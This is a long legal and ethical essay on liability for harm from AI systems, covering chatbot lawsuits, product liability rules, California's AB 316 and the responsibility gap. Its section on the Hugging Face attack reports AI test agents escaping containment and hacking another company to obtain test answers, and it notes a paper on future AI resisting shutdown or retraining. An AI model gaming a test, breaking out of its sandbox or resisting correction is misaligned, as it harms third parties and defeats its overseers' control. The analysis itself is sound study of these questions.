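A lawsuit in British Columbia over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting of February 2026 concerns what a company should do after it detects misuse. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the year before because of violent content, but had not told the police. The ban makes it hard to argue that the company had no sign of danger, but it does not show that the company knew of a planned attack.

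The safety incentive depends on how a court defines a company's duty to warn the police. If the duty covers only threats the company actually knows of, the company can avoid it by reading fewer conversations. If the duty also covers threats that reasonable monitoring would reveal, reading fewer conversations would not protect the company. But a company that fears liability for every missed threat may report many people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and the police would have trouble finding the real threats.

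### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit cites Raine's death and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, public nuisance and unfair trade practices.

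The complaint anticipates a misuse defence. It alleges that ChatGPT was unsafe when people used it as intended "or in a manner reasonably foreseen", and that OpenAI also had a duty to warn of dangers from unintended uses. It alleges defective design under both tests.

The alternative designs in the complaint are unusual. One is a chatbot without the features that caused harm, which is too vague to test. The others would have changed how OpenAI organised its work, by doing the safety testing its own scientists recommended and keeping the research teams it dissolved. A research team is not a product feature, so a court may reject this as a design claim. The same facts fit negligence much better, and the complaint alleges that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. If a jury accepted that, the company would pay damages for the decision to release the model as well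 as for what the model wrote.

Florida also seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. Unlike damages, such penalties do not shrink with a user's share of the fault. OpenAI could still bring up users' conduct, because the complaint relies on a standard that requires an injury consumers could not reasonably have avoided.

In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction that would halt new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argues in his motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed this kind of restraint. OpenAI replied that it would work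 with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). News reports have recorded no ruling on the request.

An order like this would delay a release more reliably than the prospect of damages, which a rich company can treat as a cost of business. OpenAI's reply also has some merit, since an order against one developer would leave its competitors free to continue. They might treat the order as a warning, or they might win over that developer's customers.

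### Statutes that divide responsibility

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, so plaintiffs in Europe need not argue that point, which took up much of *Garcia*. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to reputation, so it would not cover a case like the Munich publisher's.

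Under the directive, a court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. According to the explanatory text, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Terms like the ones OpenAI cited against Raine would therefore be of limited use in Europe, although a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was at fault.

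A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Suppose the user in the running example had used the advice to injure a stranger, causing the same $100,000 in harm. If the model was defective, the stranger could claim the full amount from the developer, who could then try to recover part of it from the user.

Colorado's 2026 rule instead divides liability by relative fault. Where each party owes only its own share, the developer in the same example would owe the stranger $60,000, the deployer would owe $10,000, and the stranger would have to pursue the user for the remaining $30,000. This seems fairer to the developer, but it also gives the developer a reason to spend money on proving that users or deployers were more careless. Under the European rule, that argument wouldn't reduce what the developer owes an innocent victim. That rule also leaves the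 developer to bear the loss when the user has no money, which strengthens the developer's incentive to prevent misuse by people who couldn't pay for the damage.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would set a national rule in the United States by applying ordinary product liability standards to AI developers, including those for design defect and failure to warn. It would also make deployers liable when they misuse a system and harm someone. According to the National Law Review's article on *St. Clair*, individuals, groups of plaintiffs, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in January 2027.

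### What a misuse defence rewards

The breadth of the misuse defence can determine whether a developer saves money by building a safeguard. In the example from the beginning of this section, the safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents injuries worth $4 million, so building it saves the developer money only if it expects to bear more than 25 percent of each loss. With a 60 percent share of the fault, the developer saves $2.4 million in damages. But if a broad misuse defence defeats nine claims out of ten, the developer's expected share falls to 6 percent and the safeguard saves it only $240,000. The developer will then do better to write stricter terms of use and hire good lawyers, even though the safeguard would prevent the same 40 injuries.

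Terms of use can reduce harm when developers enforce them. A developer that bans companionship apps can keep its model away from vulnerable users by checking for violations and cutting off customers who ignore the ban. If it does not enforce the ban, the ban only helps it defend itself in court.

In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), published after *Garcia*, the lawyer Lena Kempe suggests that AI companies stress-test their models for dangerous or manipulative replies, keep records of the results and disclose foreseeable risks. She also suggests contracts that prohibit customers from using a model in high-risk areas such as mental health and make them cover the cost of lawsuits arising from such uses. The testing could prevent injuries. The indemnities mostly shift legal costs to deployers, and they are worth little if the deployer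 is insolvent. This is one lawyer's advice, not a record of what companies did, but it suggests that the threat of product liability encourages some real precaution along with the paperwork.

A foreseeability test gives developers a stronger reason to look for flaws before release. If a developer expects a court to ask whether it should have anticipated the short-story trick, it has reason to pay people to try such tricks (adversarial testing) and to fix what they find. The results could become evidence against the developer, which may discourage testing. Courts can offset that risk by holding companies to what reasonable testing would have revealed, so that a company gains nothing by skipping the tests.

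Developers have a serious objection to being held liable for foreseeable misuse. Nobody can list everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask of a general-purpose model, but after an injury almost any misuse looks foreseeable. With so many users, nearly every strange request will occur, so a developer could predict in the abstract that someone would try it. If that were enough for liability, the developer would become the insurer of everything its users did, and it might withdraw useful functions to protect itself.

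The reply that a company need foresee only the general type of harm is convincing for self-harm, stalking and sexual images of real people, because these dangers are familiar and a developer can test for them without predicting the exact prompt. It would be much less convincing for a harm that nobody had seen before. The European directive allows for this by exempting a manufacturer from liability, in most circumstances, if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

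The objection about scale is harder to answer with foreseeability alone. The requirement of a reasonable alternative design answers it better, because the plaintiff must identify a change that was worth making. The user who extracted dangerous advice through a hundred innocent questions was foreseeable in the abstract, but stopping him might have meant refusing thousands of harmless questions from other people. A developer that chose to answer those questions would not have been careless.

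## Lawsuits and laws about AI systems that act on their own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its experimental models could hack, and the agents were supposed to stay inside a closed research environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports allegations that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

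The known damage was small for an attack of that size. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and nothing else that its customers use, while OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face had not sued by the end of September. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the models had done and for $100 million in computing power to build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

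Most of the usual ways of assigning responsibility fit this case badly. The agents defamed nobody, so it hardly matters whose words they produced. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone, which rules out most product liability claims. It was the developer, deployer and user, so it has no customer to accuse of misuse. It can still argue that it neither ordered nor expected what the agents did.

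### The defence that California abolished

California had already restricted that argument. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that the plaintiff blames for a harm may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI is broad enough to include search engines and social media algorithms as well as agents.

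The section leaves every other defence in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. For example, the chatbot gave a distressed user dangerous advice after he called his request research for a short story. Its developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model decided by itself to answer, but it could still argue that he would have found the same advice elsewhere, that nobody could have anticipated the trick, or that he and the deployer were more at fault. The foreseeability argument would fail now because the trick is old, but it might succeed for a new kind of failure.

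The abolished defence had probably never been much use to defendants. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a May analysis of the bill, describes it as theoretical, apparently unused in California and unlikely to succeed. The committee's best example was Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error and so risk creating strict liability. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. But it also quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from claiming that an AI had acted unforeseeably, which is close to what TechNet feared.

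The committee's summary of the bill lists none of the exceptions in the final law. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor of the bill, wrote to the governor that September that Senate amendments had removed the opposition (*Request for Signature*, 2025). Those amendments probably added the exceptions. If so, the industry gave up a weak defence and kept a strong one.

The institute supported AB 316 because it thought developers would have no financial reason to be careful if a company could shift the blame to a machine that cannot pay. The letter compares the company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog. But California's dog-bite law is stricter than AB 316. It makes owners pay for most bites even if they were careful and had no reason to think the dog dangerous, whereas AB 316 lets an AI company raise both defences.

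Developers can lose their financial reason to invest in safety if they can argue that a harm was unforeseeable. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans a test with a 10 percent chance that its agents will break into someone else's network and cause $50 million in harm. Better containment would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 2 percent, lowering the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. If the developer could always avoid liability by blaming the agents, it would save $2 million by skipping the containment. If it had to pay for all of the harm, containment would save it $4 million in expected damages, twice what the containment costs. But if it expected to defeat half of the claims by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, containment would save it only $2 million in expected damages, leaving no net gain.

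### Two suits over one attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. CNBC reported that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit in the same court on 16 November.

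| | LASST v. OpenAI | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unfair competition, resting largely on the state's anti-hacking law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Main allegation | OpenAI knowingly caused the access to Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it |
| Order sought | No unauthorised access to computers, including through agents | An end to the unlawful practices and to the nuisance |
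| Money sought | Lawyers' fees only | Civil penalties, restitution and profits |

California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for damages, but LASST owns none of the computers involved. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to challenge an unlawful business practice if it cost them money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This argument could succeed, since the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023 in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna. But the Unfair Competition Law gives private plaintiffs no damages, so the suit cannot make OpenAI pay for the harm even if LASST wins.

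LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI could reply that the law concerns harm to the plaintiff, and that the agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST merely chose to spend time on the case. A court could reasonably read the law more broadly, but OpenAI would not have this argument if Hugging Face were the plaintiff.

The order LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission, directly or through agents. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would give OpenAI and the rest of the industry a reason to change how they develop models. Hacking is already illegal, so the order would mainly add penalties for contempt of court. Because it covers only knowing access, it might not apply to another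 accidental escape. An order to monitor every test and stop it at the first sign of trouble would do more for safety.

Bonta does not have to show that the attack caused the state any loss, because a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. He argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. A public nuisance claim suits this case because the danger was much greater than the damage, and a suit for damages would have covered only what the agents did to Hugging Face.

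The state also rejects the idea that "rogue" machines were to blame. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses that idea as science fiction and calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". He argues that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This emphasis on foreseeability makes legal sense because AB 316 already rules out the defense that the agents acted by themselves, but OpenAI can still argue that the incident was not foreseeable.

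Bonta nevertheless accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is consistent with rejecting the word "rogue", because losing control of something dangerous can itself be wrongdoing. In discussing the attack, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly argues that AI companies can be responsible for models they do not fully control.

So far, the evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack consists of allegations, though both plaintiffs rely partly on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. He adds that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its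 own system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to call the later attack a surprise. The figure of 80 incidents is weaker evidence of foreseeability, because only those that OpenAI knew about before the attack could have warned it. Bonta also uses the figure to point out that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs may help OpenAI show that it took as much care as its competitors, but it also helps the state, because a lab can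 foresee a problem that every lab has identified. News reports up to early December 2026 record no ruling in either suit.

The penalties California seeks could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a judge counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a fifth of the price of the containment in the example above. If the judge counted one violation by both for every customer who had read a misleading safety promise, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. A developer cannot plan around such an uncertain amount, so the court's orders may well matter more to it than the penalties.

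### Laws that require knowledge or intent

The anti-hacking law LASST relies on applies to someone who "knowingly" gains or causes access without permission. Fraud and many crimes also depend on what a person knew or intended. AB 316 removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove each part of the claim, including what the defendant knew.

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness usually means that people believed something was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the underlying argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. But knowing that agents misbehave in general is different from knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers. Bonta's phrase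 "ignored or missed" covers both a company that knew something was wrong and one that missed the alarm, perhaps only through carelessness.

British law has a similar gap. The main hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the reported actions would probably be the kind of conduct the act ordinarily covers. The firm finds the position less clear if the complaint is that a company designed or contained the system carelessly. It asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real damage online should be an offence.

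The gap affects precautions because a knowledge requirement applies only after someone has noticed the danger. It gives a developer a strong reason to stop its agents once it detects a danger, but much less reason to set up the monitoring needed to detect one. An offence of reckless release would cover a developer that had no such monitoring. It could also frighten university researchers, who test agents with far less money for containment, so a legislature would have to specify which precautions are enough.

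Courts could instead treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's. The law normally treats a company as knowing whatever its employees learn in the course of their work. LASST cites a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to the report, some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. Such notes would be damning if human employees had written them, but a court would first have to decide whether an AI's written reasoning amounts to knowledge. Treating the agents' knowledge as the developer's would also reward developers for training their models to write down fewer doubts. If they did, safety staff, who read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, would lose one of their best warnings.

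*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that the law should avoid asking what an AI system intends and instead hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards. A court would ask whether they took reasonable care, or apply a stricter standard where the risk demands one. It could also treat them as intending the results that a reasonable person would have foreseen. On this view, replacing a human worker with a program should not reduce the care a company owes. A security firm whose staff broke into a stranger's network to finish an assignment faster would expect to be held responsible, and it should be equally responsible if its AI agents did the same.

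This proposal gives the developer, the deployer and the user each a reason to care about safety, since a court can examine the choices of all three. Its presumption of intention is more doubtful. California's anti-hacking law is in the Penal Code, and a court that stretched "knowingly" to cover OpenAI might do the same for anyone whose program entered the wrong system by mistake. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that judges may not tell criminal juries that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

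A negligence claim avoids that problem because it does not require intent. Hugging Face could try one, but American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as one. A legislature could allow damages for such losses in attacks by AI agents without changing criminal law.

### Treating agents like employees

Agency law has long dealt with people who act for others and sometimes exceed their instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI, along with the economics of delegation. The person who delegates a task, whom economists call the principal, usually knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, and has to leave it some discretion without being sure that it will stay loyal. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.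 The instruction leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it must ask for permission and whether it may pass work to other agents.

Employers usually handle these problems by paying for good work, watching employees and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on systems that quickly make large numbers of decisions nobody can interpret. The Hugging Face attack supports that doubt about monitoring, if OpenAI did learn of the attack from the victim. Punishment is also weaker because an AI agent that breaks into a network can't lose a job or go to prison as an employee could. Any deterrence from agency law must therefore act on the company. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities more visible and settle who is liable for them.

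Existing agency law does not automatically apply to AI systems. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship that both sides consent to, and its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Judges would have to extend the law by analogy to hold a company vicariously liable for its AI agents.

They would then have to decide what counts as part of the job. Conduct the employer had forbidden can still count, but conduct that served none of the employer's purposes does not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw that the owner of a rogue AI might argue that the AI had acted outside its duties. OpenAI would have trouble making this argument if the agents broke in to get the answers to its test, because they would have been pursuing the score OpenAI had asked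 for.

The argument would be stronger for an agent that abandoned its task and did something bizarre. If courts applied the rule for employees literally, they would therefore excuse a developer from liability for the failures least related to its instructions. Those are among the failures that worry safety researchers most, and a developer would have less reason to prevent them. AB 316 may block the argument in California, since making it comes close to claiming that the AI acted on its own. Elsewhere, courts could hold the company liable for everything its agents do, but that would amount to strict liability.

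The analogy also leaves it unclear who the employer is. When OpenAI tests its own agents, it is the only candidate. When a shopkeeper rents an agent to run an online store, the shopkeeper gives the orders, but only the developer can retrain the model. If the shopkeeper alone were liable, the developer's only incentive to reduce risk would come from customers refusing to buy risky agents, and a shopkeeper can hardly tell which agents are risky. Making the developer share the liability would give the party that can do most about the model a reason to take care. The shopkeeper should keep some of the liability, since the developer cannot see that a particular store gave its agent access to everyone's credit card details.

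Another approach is to ask who planned the harmful act. If the shopkeeper plans to flood a competitor's website with fake orders and tells the agent to do it, the shopkeeper bears most of the responsibility. If the agent proposes the scheme and the shopkeeper approves it, the shopkeeper and the developer whose model proposed it should probably share the damages. If the shopkeeper asks only for higher sales and the agent devises and carries out the scheme without asking, the developer bears much more responsibility. The Hugging Face attack resembles this last case, except that OpenAI also set the goal. This approach fits Yao's view that tort law should divide fault instead of classifying the AI as either a user's tool or a company's product.

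This test encourages developers to build agents that ask before taking risky steps, and to keep records, because a court can't tell who planned what without them. It also encourages users to think before they approve. But people could avoid blame by not planning anything. A user who says "get me more sales and spare me the details" would be better off than one who gives careful instructions. A developer could also shift blame to users by asking them to approve every trivial step until they clicked "yes" without reading. Courts would have to treat reckless delegation as a separate fault and give little weight to approvals that no reasonable person would have read.

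### Making an AI system a legal person

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the law could in principle treat AI systems the same way. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission did not create the status, and in 2020 the Parliament wrote that AI systems have no legal personality.

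Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection to making AI systems legal persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that legislators could do this, but warn that an AI system's makers could use it as a shield against liability. A victim would win a judgment against a machine with little or no money, while the company that built and profited from it would owe nothing.

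In the containment example, suppose the developer sets up its agents as a legal person with $5 million in assets and is not liable itself. An attack that does $50 million in harm can then cost the developer at most $5 million, and the victims would bear the other $45 million. Containment would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000, so the developer would not spend $2 million on it.

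The International Tin Council is a precedent for a separate legal person shielding its members from liability. Its members were more than 20 governments and the European Community, and it traded tin to support the price. It ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that creditors could not sue the member states, because the council was a separate legal person and the debts belonged to it alone. The creditors were experienced banks and metal traders that could have asked for guarantees, but a stranger whose network an AI agent attacks has no chance to do so.

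Compulsory insurance would answer much of the objection. If the developer had to insure its agents for the full $50 million, and the insurer could tell good containment from bad, better containment would lower the premium by about $4 million and restore the developer's incentive. But that incentive would come from the insurance, which a legislature could require of the developer directly without creating a new kind of legal person.

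Peter Salib, who argues against free speech protection for AI outputs, makes a case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. The paper is about future systems that are very capable and have goals that conflict with ours. They describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. People would want to switch off or retrain such a system, which would give it reason to resist before they could, and each side's fear of the other would make an attack more likely.

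One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. People and AI systems could then gain from trading with each other for a long time, and an attack by either side would end that trade. Promising to treat the systems kindly would not work as well, because people could break the promise once it became inconvenient. The argument holds only if the systems care about the future and expect people to respect their rights.

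Unlike the other proposals, rights of this kind would give the AI system itself a reason to take precautions, because a system that owned property could lose it in court. But it is unclear whether this would have deterred the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which seem to have been trying to raise a test score and had no use for money. A court would also have to decide whether the legal person was the model or each of the 700 agents. If it was each agent, a fine on one might not deter the next. If the incentives failed, the proposal could increase the danger, because a hostile system could use its property to buy more computing power.

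The developer's incentives depend on whether the AI system's liability would add to the developer's own or replace it. If it were added, the developer would have as much reason for care as before, except for whatever the system could pay itself. If it replaced the developer's liability, the objection that the system would shield the developer would apply in full. The argument for peaceful trade does not require the developer to escape liability.

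Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and other parts of nature. These laws make it harder for a company to present an AI system as the responsible party, but they don't determine which person or company should pay instead. On their own, they give developers little extra reason to be careful, because no American court treats an AI system as a person anyway.

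A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, barring them from marrying or running companies, and making the owner or user responsible for the harm they cause. The developer would be liable where a defect in the system's design or instructions caused the harm. Victims would not be left to seek compensation from an entity with no assets, but the first person held responsible could be a shopkeeper who rented an agent and could not have retrained it. The developer would face less risk of liability than under AB 316, which favours neither developers nor users and lets a court consider what each could have foreseen.

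## Moral arguments about where responsibility lies

Whether a developer deserves blame is a separate question from whether it must pay. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame when a learning machine does something its maker could neither predict nor prevent. They call this a responsibility gap. If they are right, a developer could release a model that hurts people without having done anything wrong.

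### The responsibility gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control to act differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack this knowledge and control over its particular actions.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

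*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines fails when the machines learn. The operator of a machine that does not learn knows from its instructions what to expect, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine, however, keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not choose that behaviour and could not have predicted it. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for them, and unrealistic to give up such machines.

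In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that its programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that it might do this, or if it had learned from its own experience, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do. Nor is the commander, who sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot be responsible either, because only something that can be punished can be responsible, and a machine that does not suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

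Sparrow concludes from this gap in responsibility that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all, because someone must be answerable for every death in war. A developer that relied on his argument to escape blame would also have to explain why it released the system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly argues that an AI agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible if neither its developer nor its user can predict what it will do.

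### How much control and foresight is enough?

Matthias's lift is an imperfect analogy for a chatbot. The lift keeps learning after it is installed, whereas a developer usually finishes training a language model before release and can test the same model that the public will use. The developer can't test every conversation, and an agent with a memory and new tools will encounter situations that no test covered, but the developer still has more control than the lift's manufacturer.

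The developer also has statistical knowledge. Matthias dismisses this too quickly in a footnote, on the grounds that knowing how often lifts perform well does not guarantee against errors. Suppose the developer in the running example simulates 100,000 conversations with distressed users who reword a refused request, and the model gives dangerous advice in 20 of them. If there are a million such conversations a year, the developer should expect about 200 dangerous replies. It does not know who will receive them, but we would blame a brewery for selling bottles if it knew that 200 of them would explode, even if it did not know which customers would be hurt.

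Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, argue that nobody can sort a neural network's outputs into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, partly because training starts from random numbers and the finished network is too complex to understand. They conclude that developers must be responsible for all of its outputs or for none. They add that people are just as hard to predict, so AI has not created a new responsibility gap. But they count an event as foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable, and people deserve blame for taking much smaller risks. By their standard, a man who speeds past a school could not foresee hitting a child, since on most days he would not hit one.

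*Find the Gap* argues that people often lack full knowledge and control of what they do, and that hardly anyone would be responsible for anything if this were enough to remove responsibility. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, regulators can still hold companies responsible for their autonomous systems when those systems behave unpredictably.

Blaming developers only for outputs they control would also reward ignorance, because a developer could avoid blame by cancelling its tests. Legal rules that require knowledge can have a similar effect.

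### Tracing harm back to the release

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he was sober when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. A developer likewise has no control over a reply at the moment the model produces it, but the developer decided earlier how to train the model, how long to test it and when to release it.

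Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Responsibility for the decision to sell is the main point for safety incentives, because developers have to take most precautions before release. A developer that recklessly releases a badly tested model deserves the same criticism whether or not anyone gets hurt, although usually nobody can sue for damages without an injury.

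When a harm is traced back to a developer, how much blame the developer deserves depends on what it knew. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its models to have, that training is "far from perfect" and that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. After publishing that, Anthropic can't call misbehaviour in general a surprise. But the statement is too broad to make the company blameworthy for every harm, just as a carmaker isn't to blame for every crash because it knows that crashes happen. Such general knowledge is a reason to take general precautions, such as releasing a model gradually, monitoring it and being able to withdraw it quickly. If a test predicts 200 dangerous replies, that gives the developer a more specific duty to fix the fault or explain why the model is worth releasing with it.

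Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice does not help when a careful developer causes a kind of harm that nobody had suspected. This leaves a small gap in responsibility, which closes once the failure becomes public.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that even this gap exists. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, either we can trace the harm to a person, who is then responsible, or we can't, and the demand to hold someone responsible was mistaken from the start. The second claim seems right about lightning, but it is less satisfying for a machine that a company built and sold, because the victim can reasonably ask why the company took the risk. If the company has a good answer, Tigard is right that there is no blame left to assign. But someone has to ask first, and in a related paper, *Technological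 Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he treats demands for answers as one way of locating responsibility.

### When many people contribute

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He describes a self-driving car that speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it to. Kiener thinks the engineer and the owner must both answer for the crash, even if neither was careless, because each helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against.

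He uses "answering" to mean explaining their conduct to the victims and acknowledging their part in what happened, which is much less than accepting blame or paying damages. He compares them to a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver for the death, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on.

Kiener also rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each person's slice shrinks as more people join in. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. This weakens Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what a truly autonomous agent does. Even if an AI system could be responsible for its own acts, as the philosopher Christian List suggests some might be, its developer could be fully responsible too. Damages are different, because a victim should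 not be compensated twice for the same harm.

A duty to explain will not change a developer's spending much unless someone checks whether the explanation is true, because an explanation costs little. A company can also be at fault when none of its employees is. One team may know that the model complies with harmful requests framed as fiction, while another knows that many of its users are in distress. If nobody's job is to put these facts together, the fault lies in how the company organised its work, and blaming a single engineer would not fix it.

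### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the automated system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring clog for weeks to avoid shutting the reactor down. Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features were switched off while the software was driving.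 Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

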